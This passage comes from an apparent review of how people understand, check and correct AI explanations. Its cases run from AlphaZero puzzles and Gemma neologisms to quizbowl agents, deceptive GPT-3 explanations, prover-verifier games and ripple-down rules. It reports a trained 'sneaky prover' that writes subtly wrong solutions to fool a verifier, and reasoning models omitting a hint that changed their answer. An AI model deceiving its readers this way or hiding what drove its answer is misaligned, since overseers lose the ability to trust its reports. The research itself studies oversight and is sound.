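All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had no effect, chance would produce at least eight improvements among those ten changes about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, two losses and three ties that add up to 11 puzzles would give at least about 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would still be more than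 twice the error, but the result is less certain than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they trained another copy of that version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that copy learned much less. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group. Looking at AlphaZero's answers to any set of hard positions might have encouraged the grandmasters to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that players at this level routinely look for such moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since there were only four per concept.

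An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable way to measure learning from a much stronger player, though it meant that no objection to the move could succeed. Chess players often refute a move by finding a strong reply, and the grandmasters could look for one in the lines they were shown. But if one of them had found a better move than AlphaZero's, the study would have counted it as a mistake.

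Nobody can say exactly what the players learned, either. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but warn that this description may not capture it. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common. The study is an odd case by Michie's standards, because AlphaZero appears to have taught people to perform better without meeting his condition for a strong system.

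### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid having to develop a common language with AlphaZero. One of them, Been Kim, has also argued for developing that language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. A familiar word can hide the difference. If researchers call a part of a network that responds to cheerful and gloomy text a "sentiment neuron", they may forget that what it responds to probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the word means.

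Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe any new concept with existing words, but they think the descriptions would be too long to work with. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Chess players likewise need "fork" and "pin" to discuss a game at a reasonable speed. This is a good argument for abbreviations, but it doesn't help with a concept that nobody can describe at any length. People would have to learn such a concept from examples, as the grandmasters did.

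Hewitt and colleagues also tried their proposal on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The researchers added a new word and wrote prompts that contained it, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, until the model favoured the preferred responses, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

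Researchers taught Gemma one new word for keeping to a requested length and another for variety. In tests that asked for several hundred words, Gemma never reached the requested length without the first word, but many of its responses did with it. The researchers tested the second word by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Using the word made Gemma much more likely to guess it.

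In both cases people supplied the meaning and the machine learned it. For explanation, people need to learn a meaning from the machine, and only one experiment attempted that. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word, written as *good* with a small *m* for "machine", on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an "extremely good" response in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused. The refusal reveals something about Gemma's standards, but the researchers could also have learned it from the scores, since refusals often scored lowest.

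### Could a person catch a misuse?

The value of a new word depends on how well people can check the machine's use of it. Anyone can count the words in a response or tally the guesses from 1 to 9. But if Gemma applies its own version of "good" to a dull recipe, a user can't tell whether the model made a mistake or she misunderstood the word. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as getting the responses they want. Such success shows that people can use the word to control the model, which they can do without knowing what the word does inside it.

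One solution might be to ask the model what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with new words for seven kinds of response, including flattering, wrong and single-sentence ones. They checked each description by replacing the new word with it in the prompt. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples, and the long descriptions closed 83 per cent. So the descriptions often contained real information about the words.

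But a description can pass this test and still mislead a person. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of Gemma's suggestions was "lack". They then asked questions with a request for "a lack answer", and Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even larger on Gemini, a bigger Google model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A person who looked up the new word and read "lack" would have no reason to expect short answers. For the word that produced wrong answers, the suggested synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini".

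The test replaces the new word with a description and observes a model, so it shows only how the description affects models. Finding out whether people understand the word would require testing people. For example, they could study some responses that Gemma labels good in its own sense and some that it doesn't, then sort 100 new ones. Someone who matched Gemma's labels on 90 would have a fair chance of noticing when it misapplied the word, while someone who matched on 50 would have learned the word but not what it means.

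The last round of puzzles in the AlphaZero study was a test of this kind, although the concepts had no names. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 24 of 51 cases. That is impressive for puzzles this hard, but it would not let them supervise AlphaZero. They would have the same problem as Michie's two supervisors, because when a grandmaster disagrees with AlphaZero about such a position, the grandmaster has most likely still missed something.

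### A word that players can use against each other

Browne's eventual win against Thompson's table shows how a good new word can help explain chess moves. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*, an annotated record of the games, describes the last 16 moves as a repeated *zugzwang*. Chess players borrowed this German word for a position in which a player would be all right if he didn't have to move. For example, a rook may be safe beside its king until its owner has to move and every available move makes things worse.

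A beginner can learn the word "zugzwang" because its definition uses terms she already knows, such as "move" and "worse". A few examples will then teach her to recognise cases she could not spot from the definition alone. If a grandmaster or a program says that Black is in zugzwang, she can also refute the claim by pointing to one harmless move. She may need help to be sure that the move is harmless, but she knows what to look for.

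An explanation in a language the person understands must offer familiar terms to start from, a way to learn the unfamiliar ones, and a meaning clear enough for the person to say that a claim is false. Thompson's table offered none of these to the masters who faced it. AlphaZero's puzzles gave the grandmasters familiar pieces and a way to learn, but a grandmaster who doubted that a fifth position belonged with the other four had no harmless move to point to as evidence that the claim was false.

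## Explanations written by language models: fluent, persuasive and sometimes wrong

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had no words for what the program had learned. A language model avoids this problem by writing about each case in terms the reader already knows. But it can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so a reader may understand an explanation and still not know whether to believe it.

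### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Other people had built the agents in an open competition, using language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. Each team had up to three people and two agents, and the players knew the agents only by nicknames.

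Players saw explanations on "bonus" questions, which have three parts. Each part went like this:

1. The players agreed on a guess without any help.
2. They saw a guess from each of their two agents, with a confidence score and an explanation.
3. They kept their own guess, adopted an agent's or gave a new answer.

In one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron has atomic number 5 and fluorine 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen, which the players guessed. One agent had the right method but got the sum wrong and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence. The players kept nitrogen, despite carbon's higher confidence score.

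In 1,440 such decisions, the players' first guess was right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answer 81.7 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have scored 77.6 per cent. The players seldom gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7 per cent of the time) or kept a wrong answer when an agent offered the right one (3.9 per cent).

Little of the credit belongs to the explanations. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what players cited when they revised an answer. In 682 cases, the players had different answers to choose from, at least one of which was right. The team took an answer that both agents had given in 55 per cent of those cases and relied on its own knowledge of the subject in 34 per cent. Players cited an explanation in 4.4 per cent, or about 30 decisions, and were right in 25 of them. They cited a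 confidence score even less often, and were then right only about half the time. Explanations may have helped more often than these figures show, because an explanation could remind players of something they knew, and the researcher would then have recorded the decision as based on knowledge.

Players were influenced much more by an agent agreeing with them, and this could mislead them. In 31 cases, the players' first guess was wrong, one agent gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The players kept their wrong answer in 20 of those cases. When neither agent supported their wrong guess, they kept it only 2 per cent of the time.

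Players also learned which agents to believe by watching them. When the two agents disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament. On another type of question, which agents could answer without asking anyone, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have without it, though they usually muted later than was ideal.

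### Quotation marks and understanding

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation to find out what made players choose one over another. Software calculated 49 of them, including length, hedging words and the number of words shared with the question. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated the other eight, such as whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence. The researchers then used each feature on its own to predict whether the agent's answer was right and, separately, which of two explanations the players would choose. They made these predictions with logistic regression, which converts a feature's value into a probability.

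| Strong predictors of a right answer | Strong predictors of the players' choice |
|---|---|
| Understands what the question asks (76%) | Contains quotation marks (70%) |
| Cites specific clues as evidence (74%) | Close in meaning to the question (66%) |
| Shows knowledge of the subject (74%) | Shares many words with the question (63%) |

These features can occur separately, as in this invented example. Two agents are asked which element takes its name from the country where Marie Curie was born. One writes: 'The question asks for an "element" connected with "Marie Curie", and the element most closely connected with Marie Curie is radium.' The other writes that Curie was born in Warsaw, so the country is Poland and the element is polonium. The explanation for radium has quotation marks and repeats much of the question, but it ignores the clue about the country, which the explanation for polonium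 uses.

The percentages are less impressive than they look. The agents were right about 59 per cent of the time, so always predicting "right" would have scored about 59 per cent, and the best feature improves on that by some 17 points. GPT-4o may also have known many of the answers. A judge who knows that the answer is polonium will probably think the explanation for polonium shows a better understanding of the question, so some of the difference between the two columns may come from GPT-4o's knowledge, which the players did not share.

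Citing evidence was the only feature in the top ten for both predictions. It can't have swayed players very strongly, since GPT-4o's ratings together predicted their choices with only 44 to 58 per cent accuracy. But players abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations referred to specific clues. In one game, one agent repeated the players' guess with 95 per cent confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence. One player said of the less confident agent, whose explanation drew on the text of the question, "I trust [System 1's] citation more". The team switched to that agent's answer and was right, whereas most teams in this kind of situation stuck with their mistake.

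Players can easily check a cited clue because they have just heard the question. That would explain why citing clues helps, but citations were not assigned at random, so the agents that cited clues may have been better agents or had easier questions.

### Persuaded by a paragraph

Quiz players know their subject, but people who know less can be much easier to persuade, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found with 283 people in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Each participant looked at data about 15 university students, such as grades and debts, and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. After each prediction they saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, and they could then change their answer. Some also saw how much each fact had mattered to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.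 A conventional program produced these explanations, not a language model, but the experiment still shows the effect that putting reasons into prose can have.

People switched to the AI's answer 42.9 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them. For participants without experience of AI, the text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, so if a third would have switched without it, about 77 per cent would switch after reading it. The bar chart also had a large effect, but the highlighting had no clear effect, even though it conveyed the same kind of information. These estimates are rough, and the multiplier for the text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to almost 22. The text and the bar chart were also tested in a later round of the study with a different AI, so format may not fully explain the difference.

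The text did not help people inexperienced with AI tell good suggestions from bad ones. They switched 76.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. People with experience of AI did somewhat better with the same text, switching 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of the time respectively.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them, and 87 per cent of the people who saw that explanation missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. The test was unfair in one respect, because the instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everybody. But people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with their own answer as on one that disagreed. If people also behave this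 way outside experiments, they are least likely to read an explanation when the AI has made the same mistake as they have.

### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people something to check an explanation against. They asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Four verdicts were right and four wrong, and in each group the model expressed high certainty about half and low certainty about the others. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. All of them could open the two documents on which the verdict rested. (The experiment also forms a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.)

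One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model's verdict was "false", with 31 per cent certainty. Participants saw one of three things beside it:

- **An explanation of the verdict.** The claim comes from a misrepresented quotation. In the original, badly placed windmills may never repay the energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years.
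- **An explanation of the uncertainty.** Some phrases in the evidence contradict the claim, which raises the model's certainty that it is false. Others match the claim, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", which lowers it.
- **No explanation.** One sentence repeats the verdict and the certainty.

| Share of verdicts that people used | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
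|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 65.6% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 50.0% | 45.7% | 43.8% |

People in all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong verdicts was 37 points with an explained verdict, 39 with explained uncertainty and 37 with no explanation. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Stated certainty influenced people, who used 62.6 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of the others, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was right.

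Participants reported basing 67.8 per cent of their decisions partly on the evidence, compared with 51.8 per cent on the AI's explanation. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Of the people who got no explanation, 83 per cent opened everything, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got one. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, though these correlations were weak.

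Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. Their results are consistent with this, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. It also tested only four wrong verdicts, and participants lost nothing by refusing a verdict. "Do more research" would be a less attractive choice for someone with a queue of claims to process.

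The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics, so a false document with many figures might have convinced them.

### Good logic for a false headline

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants had no documents to open. After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only this verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had obtained the explanations by giving GPT-3 a headline followed by "This is true because" or "This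 is false because" and letting it finish the sentence. They called an explanation deceptive if it supported the wrong verdict.

A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points more for false headlines and 0.40 points more for true ones.

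Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may have had the same advantages as fake news, such as novelty and emotional content. Another possibility is that honest explanations may have had little left to change, since many people presumably started with roughly the right view of a headline. The researchers also did not include the comparison of deceptive with honest explanations in their registered plan. The finding that explanations add to the effect of a wrong verdict is better supported, because people were randomly assigned to receive verdicts with or without explanations.

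The experiment also tested whether people notice bad logic, because only some of the explanations were valid arguments for the AI's verdict. Take the headline "Vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis", which appears in the paper as an illustration. Here are two invented explanations for calling it true:

- "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source, and such emissions cause the climate crisis." This is valid, but its first premise is false.
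- "Making vaccines involves freeze-drying, which uses a lot of energy." This may be true, but it doesn't show that vaccines are the leading cause of anything.

When explanations supported false headlines, invalid ones left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, and Danry and colleagues found no sign that the invalid ones increased belief at all. Validity made no significant difference when an explanation argued that a true headline was false.

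So people do seem to notice, at least some of the time, when a reason doesn't support a conclusion, and they can do this without knowing anything about vaccines. But this ability would not have helped them find the truth in this experiment, because the researchers had made invalid explanations about equally common among the honest and the deceptive ones. To reject the explanation about vaccine factories, a reader has to know that its premise is false or be able to look it up.

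People who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of the tendency to reflect before answering made no significant difference.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

If readers can't always spot a false premise, another approach is to train the model to write text whose mistakes are easy to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with primary-school arithmetic problems.

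OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that human contractors, given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

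The remedy was a game with three roles:

- The *verifier* is a small model that estimates whether a solution is correct. In the main runs it was about a thousandth of the size of the model that wrote the solutions.
- The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The *sneaky prover* tries to write incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

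Both provers are the same large model with different instructions. In each round the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, for which they knew the right answers, and then trained the provers against it. Write $V'$ for the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

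The helpful prover is supposed to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones. If the helpful prover writes a correct solution that the verifier scores as 0.6 more convincing than average, its reward is 0.6. An incorrect solution with the same score gets −0.6, and a correct solution that scores below average gets −1. The helpful prover can therefore be penalized more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training went worse with one that put correctness first.

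The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, even though the training never involved a human reader. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and far more of the solutions were correct.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model that the researchers had rewarded only for right answers, a loss of accuracy they call the *legibility tax*. The game also produced a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers, which rules out many of the questions that people most want help with.

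Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model sacrifices to make its solutions readable. They first train one model only to get answers right. They then keep that model unchanged and train a second, a "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. But readers then see the translator's text, which may not reflect how the first model reached its answer.

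### Why readable reasoning may not be faithful

That gap is acceptable if people only want to check the answer. But, as with the penicillin recommendation for John Jones, an unfaithful explanation can mislead people about what the system will do in the next case.

The explanations in Danry and colleagues' study are an extreme case of unfaithfulness. The researchers chose each verdict before GPT-3 wrote reasons for it, so the reasons could not report how anyone had reached it. A model that explains its own answer afterwards can do much the same thing. It computes each word from the text so far, which now includes the answer, so it tends to continue with reasons that suit the answer. Unless training checks those reasons against the calculation behind the answer, it does not push the model towards reasons that match.

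Newer "reasoning models" write out their reasoning before they answer, so what they write can influence the answer, but it may still leave out other things that did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out just to be brief.

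Both models are now old, and the test lends itself to a particular kind of omission, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out, whereas a hard calculation may force it to write down the intermediate steps it needs. But a reader who saw only the question, the professor's hint and a page of sensible chemistry could not tell that the hint had changed the model's answer.

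Reasoning can also become hard to read, as it did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only right answers. The same happened in 2025 with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by rewarding correct answers, whose reasoning switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance. Such a reward makes the reasoning easier to follow but not more complete.

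Measuring faithfulness is an unsolved problem, because nobody has a plain-language record of a model's calculation to compare its explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, has a chapter testing how reliable the existing measures for written reasoning are. It also includes a method meant to produce more faithful explanations, which first identifies the phrases that affected the model's certainty and then has the model describe them in sentences.

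Warren and colleagues used this method for their explanations of uncertainty. It produced the windmill explanation, with its odd remark about "expended to" and "invested in building". The explanation of the verdict, which the model wrote more freely, is much easier to read and makes a better argument. Participants rated the two kinds almost equally helpful, at 3.80 out of 5 for uncertainty and 3.88 for the verdict. One participant who saw the uncertainty explanations called some of them "very contradictory and confused". Readers can judge from the text whether an explanation is clear and gives good reasons, but not whether it is faithful.

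Users can sometimes check whether an explanation reflects what decided the verdict by changing the evidence. A user who doubts that the quotation about good wind sites mattered could delete it and ask for a new verdict. If the model's certainty doesn't change, the quotation probably didn't decide the verdict, however well the explanation reads. If the certainty drops, that is some evidence that the explanation is right.

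## Rule systems that people correct with counterarguments

A user who spots a mistake in a language model's explanation can ignore the answer, but the model may well make the same mistake for the next user. In some systems built from explicit rules, the user can state what is wrong, and that statement becomes a new rule that changes later outputs.

PEIRS, a program at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, worked this way from 1991 to 1995. It wrote comments that helped doctors interpret laboratory results, such as hormone levels in a patient's blood. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day and commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments. Srinivasan and colleagues write that PEIRS relied entirely on the pathologist's ability to read, understand and refute its explanations. Each refutation led to a new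 rule.

Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* reports that PEIRS entered routine use with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A doctor training in chemical pathology wrote them without a programmer's help, adding on average a little more than one a day over four years of use. By contrast, when a physician rejected MYCIN's advice, the rule behind it did not change.

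### One rule and one exception

The method behind PEIRS has the name *ripple-down rules*. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains it with animals instead of blood tests:

1. The first animal croaks and reproduces in water. The expert says that it is a frog and writes a rule: if an animal croaks, it is a frog. The program stores this frog alongside the rule.
2. Later a toad arrives. It also croaks and reproduces in water, but it has black spots and short back legs. The program answers "frog", because the animal croaks.
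3. The expert rejects this and enters "toad". To justify the change, she has to pick at least one feature that distinguishes the toad from the stored frog. Suppose she picks the short back legs.
4. The program attaches an exception to the first rule: if an animal croaks *and* has short back legs, it is a toad. It stores the toad alongside the exception.

In the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or edits a rule. The first rule still applies to croaking animals unless an exception overrides it. The stored frog is still classified as a frog because its record doesn't mention short back legs.

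The expert refuted an inductive argument by agreeing that the animal croaked and pointing out a fact that the explanation had left out. John Jones's physician did much the same with the laboratory report on his resistant strain, but here the program will take the new fact into account from now on.

However, the method protects earlier answers only for the stored cases. If the expert had picked the black spots instead, the program would call the next spotted frog a toad, even if it had correctly identified a dozen spotted frogs before. It would have no record of those frogs because they never required a new rule. Somebody would have to notice the mistake and add an exception to the exception.

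Richards attributes the design to the observation that experts justify a conclusion for the case in front of them rather than explain how they reached it. This fits Clancey's experience with physicians, who struggled to justify general rules they followed. It is much easier to say how one case differs from another, such as a particular toad from a particular frog. Pathologists who use PEIRS's commercial successors typically take a minute or two to add a rule. One set of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours of work in its first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year.

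### What the pathologist could not fix

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that PEIRS could not form hypotheses of its own. It could draw a tired pathologist's attention to something in the data, but it could only suggest interpretations that someone had entered. Its vocabulary was also largely fixed. If two patients had different diseases but looked identical in the features the program could describe, the pathologist could see that a comment was wrong but could not write an exception.

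The method also depends on the person's objections being correct. A pathologist who mistakenly rejects a good comment makes the program worse for similar patients, and one who overlooks a bad comment leaves the fault uncorrected.

PEIRS ended because the hospital's new information system couldn't exchange cases with it. Members of the group behind it helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems. According to the company's own documents, its customers' systems produce more than 28 million patient reports a year, and more than 80 per cent of the patient-specific reports go out without a human check. In those cases, nobody reads the program's reasoning before the doctor receives the comment. A pathologist can still add an exception, but only after somebody has noticed a problem.

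Exceptions can also correct systems whose reasoning nobody can read. *Paul Compton's home page*, by one of the method's developers, describes rules that wrap around another program, including a machine-learned one. The program's answer stands unless a rule overrides it. An expert can then reject an answer and make the correction last, but she is correcting the output and may have no explanation to refute.

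### Which arguments survive

Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and two people may add conflicting rules, so a system needs a way to work out which conclusions to accept. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a very general one, the *abstract argumentation framework*. It is a pair $\langle \text{Args}, \text{Att} \rangle$, where Args is a set of arguments and Att lists which arguments attack which. The framework is abstract because it does not represent what the arguments are about.

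Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, restate the main definitions:

- A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. In Dung's terms, the argument is then acceptable with respect to the set.
- A set is *conflict-free* if none of its members attack each other.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest conflict-free set that defends all its members and contains everything it defends.

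You can find the grounded extension of a small framework by hand. You first accept every argument that has no attackers and reject everything those arguments attack. You then accept any argument whose attackers you have all rejected, reject everything it attacks, and repeat this step until nothing changes.

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) adapts an example from software that helps the Dutch police find fraudulent online shops. In a simplified version, argument C attacks argument B, which attacks argument A. An officer later adds an invented fourth argument, D, to attack C.

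| Argument | Before D | After D |
|---|---|---|
| A: An investigation found that the shop's web address is suspicious, so the shop is fraudulent | Accepted | Rejected |
| B: The chamber of commerce has the address on its register, so the suspicious address does not show fraud | Rejected | Accepted |
| C: The registration ended recently, so the address is no longer on the register | Accepted | Rejected |
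| D: The notice that ended the registration concerns a different shop with a similar name | – | Accepted |

Before the officer adds D, nothing attacks C, so we accept it. C attacks B, so we reject B. A then has no accepted attacker, so we accept A and conclude that the shop is fraudulent. After the officer adds D, we accept D, reject C, accept B and reject A. D reverses the status of all three earlier arguments, although it isn't about fraud. Rejecting A shows only that this argument doesn't establish fraud, not that the shop is honest.

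The procedure cannot start when every argument has an attacker. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, for example, the grounded extension is empty. The same happens when two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either. In Borg and Bex's fuller version of the police example, "the address is on the register" and "the address is not on the register" attack each other in this way, so the grounded extension leaves open whether the shop is fraudulent. Their framework also has four larger sets of arguments that defend themselves successfully, and the shop is fraudulent in only one of them. To get a verdict, somebody has to decide which of the conflicting arguments takes priority.

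### Letting the user set the priority

In machine coaching, a method from Loizos Michael of the Open University of Cyprus, the user can decide. Michael (2019), in *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching*, gives the example of a phone assistant that silences a call at 10:30 on a Monday morning. When the user asks why, the explanation draws on these rules:

1. Monday to Friday are not days off.
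2. Between 9 am and 5 pm, unless it is a day off, the user is at work.
3. If the user is at work and giving a talk, the assistant may not interrupt.

A further rule disables ringing whenever the assistant may not interrupt. The user accepts all the facts but replies, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" This becomes a new rule that the assistant may interrupt if a call comes from the spouse's number. The new rule has priority over the one about talks. The next time the spouse calls during a talk, the two rules support contradictory conclusions, but only the new one counts as an attack on the other, so the phone rings.

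Michael contrasts this with learning from the user's behaviour. An assistant might notice that the user keeps answering their spouse's calls even when the phone is silent, and infer an exception for that number. But if the user is travelling overseas and those calls arrive between midnight and 6 am, the assistant might infer that night calls are welcome from anyone. The user can resolve this ambiguity with one sentence.

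In Michael's example, however, the new rule also overrides a rule against interruptions between midnight and 6 am. The user was complaining about a call during a talk and may not have meant for the phone to ring at 3 am.

Michael also considers whether an animal that has feathers, lives in Antarctica and looks funny has wings. Suppose, using rules invented for this illustration, that a program reasons that feathered animals are birds, that birds fly, and that whatever flies has wings. A person can object that a funny-looking bird from Antarctica is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, and give "penguins don't fly" priority over "birds fly". The program can then no longer conclude that the animal has wings, even though penguins have them. The person was right to reject the explanation, but she needs to add the rule "birds have wings" to recover the correct answer. Coaching allows both corrections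 because the person can respond to an unconvincing explanation as well as to a wrong answer.

### What coaching is proved to achieve

Michael gives a mathematical guarantee for this kind of learning. Let $x$ be a case, such as an incoming call, and let $y$ be the program's output, including its explanation. Write $f(x, y)$ for the coach's advice in response, with $f(x, y) = \emptyset$ if the coach has none. The program has to learn a policy $h$ that seldom prompts any advice. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it should end up, except with probability at most $\delta$, with a policy such that

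$$P\big(f(x, h(x)) = \emptyset\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, there is at least a 99 per cent chance of reaching a policy that the coach would not object to in at least 95 per cent of new cases. The learning time must also be at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the size of the cases and the size of the coach's advice function. This rules out exponential growth, but a user can't work out from it how many calls she will have to object to.

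Michael proves that such a learner exists if the coach gives advice by identifying a rule that the explanation omitted, identifying a superfluous rule, or offering a counterargument to a weak explanation. In the proof, the learner adds and drops rules in response to this advice.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the ones the program learned from, and that the coach's advice follows a fixed function, so that the same output in the same case always gets the same response. A user's divorce, for example, may change both the cases and the advice.

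The theorem also concerns whether the coach objects to the program's explanations, not whether they are correct. Michael says the goal is to conform to the advice rather than to work out what advice would be correct. A physician who wrongly believes that a drug is safe for children could coach a program into making the same error, and the program would still fully meet the standard. A program whose coach never reads the explanations would also meet it, because that coach never objects.

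Michael cites the psychologist Hugo Mercier's view that people are lazy when they produce arguments alone but demanding when they evaluate other people's. Coaches who were this demanding of an AI system's explanations would seldom accept a bad one, but many participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment hardly read the explanations. Coaching may work best where mistakes are annoying and obvious, because someone who has just missed an important call because of their phone has more reason to pay attention than those participants did.

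### Arguments from a language model

PEIRS and the phone assistant need people to write their rules. A language model can produce arguments on almost any subject, so it might supply a framework with arguments that nobody had to write in advance. Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, define the kind of explanation that this would require. They distinguish three formats for explaining a verdict on a claim:

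- A *free-form* explanation is a sequence of statements, like an ordinary paragraph.
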